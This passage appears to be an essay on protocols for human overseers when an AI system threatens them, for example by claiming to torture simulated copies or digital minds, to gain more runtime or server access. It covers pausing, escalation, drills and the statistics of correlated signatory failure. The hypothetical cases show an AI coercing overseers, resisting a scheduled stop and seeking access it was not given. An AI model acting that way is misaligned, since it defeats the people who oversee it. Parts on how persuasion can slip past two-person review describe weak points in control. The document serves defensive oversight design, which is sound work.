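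### Three cases

#### A copy threat

Late in a shift, a system tells an overseer that it is running copies of them and asks for one more hour before its scheduled stop. It is fine if the overseer reads the whole message before recognising the threat, as they may. They press pause, check the log and phone the duty officer to report that the system wants another hour and says people will suffer otherwise.

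The duty officer doesn't ask for details. They confirm that the system is paused, send a colleague to take over and ask engineers to look for unexplained use of processors. Specialists read the log the next day. No one has to estimate the probability that the overseer is a copy.

If the overseer is a copy, following the procedure may cause them terrible harm. The procedure exists to protect the world outside the simulation, and overseers should know this when they agree to follow it. Someone who can't accept that should do a different job, and it is much better for a laboratory to find this out in advance than during a threat.

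#### A threat to other simulated minds

Now suppose the system says it is running a thousand simple digital minds and will torture them unless the overseer gives it access to another server. The overseer does the same things, but the engineers have to act faster, because this threat is easier to carry out than one against copies.

Pausing the system stops anything it is running on the same machine, so the overseer may already have done the most useful thing possible. Minds on another machine would keep running, so the duty officer needs the power to pause other jobs that the system started, and a list of engineers to wake up. If the minds are on computers that the laboratory doesn't control, the procedure can't rescue them, and granting the server wouldn't reliably do so either.

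#### A true warning or a report of distress

A system might also write that part of its training is distressing and ask the overseer to stop that training. This sets off the trigger because the harm it describes depends on the overseer's decision. The overseer can't tell from the words alone whether the report is sincere, but doesn't need to know before pausing. Pausing temporarily grants the request, has little downside, and gives the system no new powers.

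After the phone call, people who study the welfare of AI systems should read the report within a fixed time, perhaps two days, and record what they decided and why. Without a deadline, a laboratory could follow the procedure and never read the report.

Existing company rules offer little help with this case. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic has banned users from being persistently and needlessly cruel to Claude since 12 November 2026. The ban exempts model testing and research, where most overseers would meet such a report. According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15 to 20 percent, which no overseer could check during a shift.

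Ending the session abruptly could also teach a system to keep quiet. The standard closing message is meant to reduce this risk. It might read, "This session has ended. People will review what you wrote." The software sends the same message after a threat, so the message doesn't reward the threat. The laboratory must make sure that the message is true.

The system may still not believe them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that developers have to test their models in many invented situations. A model that receives a friendly offer could reasonably suspect another test, and by default it can't tell whether it is talking to a representative of the company. A laboratory that wants honest reports needs to build a record of keeping its word and give systems a way to report problems outside their conversations with overseers.

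### Where the procedure fails

Many ordinary messages make harm depend on a decision, such as "If you stop this process now, you will corrupt the database." If one message in 1,000 sets off the trigger by accident and each overseer reads 200 messages a day, each overseer will have a false alarm about once a working week. A team of 50 will have ten a day, so people will soon stop phoning.

A laboratory can reduce the number of false alarms by listing technical warnings, such as overheating or data loss, that overseers handle in the normal way and check against an instrument. Some messages will still be hard to classify. Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a good health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful one. The distinction is sensible, but a true warning can also be frightening. A system could also put its threat in a short story or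 a code comment. Overseers who are unsure should phone, and the laboratory should count the false alarms and adjust the list.

Threats with a deadline, such as a claim that the torture starts in ten minutes, are harder to handle. In most cases the overseer should just write the threat down. But if the system helps to run a hospital or a power station, pausing it may be dangerous, and a real emergency may leave no time for a phone call. The laboratory therefore has to decide beforehand what an overseer may do alone. Switching to manual control and cutting a network connection are reasonable choices, because neither gives the system anything new. There could be an emergency in which the only remedy is to give the system more access, and the procedure would then make things worse. A laboratory that adopts it is betting that false emergencies of this kind will be much more common than real ones.

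A chief executive might read the log, become convinced and order the release. Authentication wouldn't stop this, because the order is genuine. The laboratory can require its leaders to use the scheduled review like everyone else, and make one of the required signatories someone they can't dismiss. It can also keep logs of threats away from them. These measures don't bind a leader who can rewrite the procedure, in which case only someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court, could stop the release.

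The hardest failure to detect occurs when an overseer comes to agree with the system before noticing the trigger. They think they have understood something important and that the procedure was written for other situations, so they don't feel manipulated. They can't release the system themselves, but they could leave a worrying result out of a report or spend weeks persuading the colleague whose signature is required.

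The protection has to come from measures that don't depend on the overseer's judgement. The log is saved automatically where overseers can't edit it. Sessions end after a fixed time, and a different overseer takes the next one. Colleagues read a random sample of conversations, in small amounts. Overseers report on the form what they have already done for the system. The promise not to penalise them makes an honest answer more likely, and punishing one overseer for confessing would probably deter others.

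### Running the drills

Overseers need testing, just as AI models do. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow its written rules, and it publishes tests to measure how far they fall short.

Engineers can check one part of the procedure without a psychological test. They log in with an overseer's account and try to release the system, extend its running time and edit a log. If any attempt succeeds, the laboratory has a fault to fix. Engineers should repeat the check after every software update.

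The rest of the procedure has to be tested with unannounced drills. A tester inserts a scripted message into an ordinary session, and the software records whether the overseer replied, how soon they pressed pause and what they told the duty officer. Staff agree to the drills beforehand but don't know when they will happen. When the overseer phones, the duty officer looks up whether the message is a drill and tells them immediately, so they aren't left worrying about invented victims. The testers also have to keep their scripts out of the system's memory and training data.

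Frequent drills may lead overseers to assume that every threat is a drill. This does no harm if they still follow the written procedure, but an overseer who is sure nothing is at stake might play along out of curiosity. CISA's rule for bomb threats also applies here, so overseers should treat the message as real until the duty officer says otherwise.

Laboratories could learn more by comparing people who have the written procedure with people who don't. In March 2026, Google DeepMind released the materials for its human-participant studies of AI manipulation so that other researchers can reuse the method. It warns that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Drills at work partly avoid this problem.

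### How many drills are enough?

Suppose overseers fail a drill with probability *f*, and that each drill is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* drills is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record. With 100 drills, that rate is 2.95 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect record would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians would say that the rate is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer, except when drills are very few.

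| Drills with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Overseers who pass all 100 drills could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent, which is high for this job. At that rate, there would be about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in ten real threats. If the true rate were 1 percent, 100 drills would show no failures more than a third of the time.

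Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 drills with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. A team of 50 overseers, each drilled monthly, would need five years to complete 3,000. By then, many staff would have left, and the laboratory would be running quite different systems.

The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real threats. Three thousand drills based on ten scripts test only those ten scripts. The scripts also come from human testers, and a future system may be more persuasive than they are. Running more drills can't fix this, so a laboratory shouldn't give overseers back the power to concede even if they fail only 1 drill in 1,000.

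Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. If 8 overseers in 100 reply to the system before pressing pause, the laboratory can discover and correct that fault without running thousands of drills.

### Why a second person may add little

If two people each wrongly approve a release 1 time in 100, the chance that both do so is 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 1 message in 100 would persuade anyone who read it, and the other 99 would persuade nobody. Each person still fails 1 time in 100, but if both read the same message, they always fail together, so the second person adds no safety.

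Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of each person's failures that come from messages that would persuade anyone. The chance that both fail is then approximately

*s* × *f* + ((1 − *s*) × *f*)²

With *f* at 1 in 100, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both people fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
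| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap in the two signatories' failures removes most of the benefit of requiring both. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the pair is about eleven times more likely to fail than if their failures were independent. A third or fourth signatory would hardly help, because the messages that persuade everyone would persuade them too.

Testing each person separately can't show whether two overseers would fail on the same script, since each might pass 99 drills in 100 either way. Testers have to give the same scripts to several people and check whether they fail on the same ones. They can do this with volunteers, away from the system.

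The better remedy is to keep the argument from reaching the second person. Someone who sees only "the system asked for another hour and gave people's suffering as the reason" can't be persuaded by an argument they haven't read. This works only if the first person doesn't pass the reasoning on, even in casual conversation, and the system can't contact the second person directly. The system also shouldn't be able to find out who the second person is.
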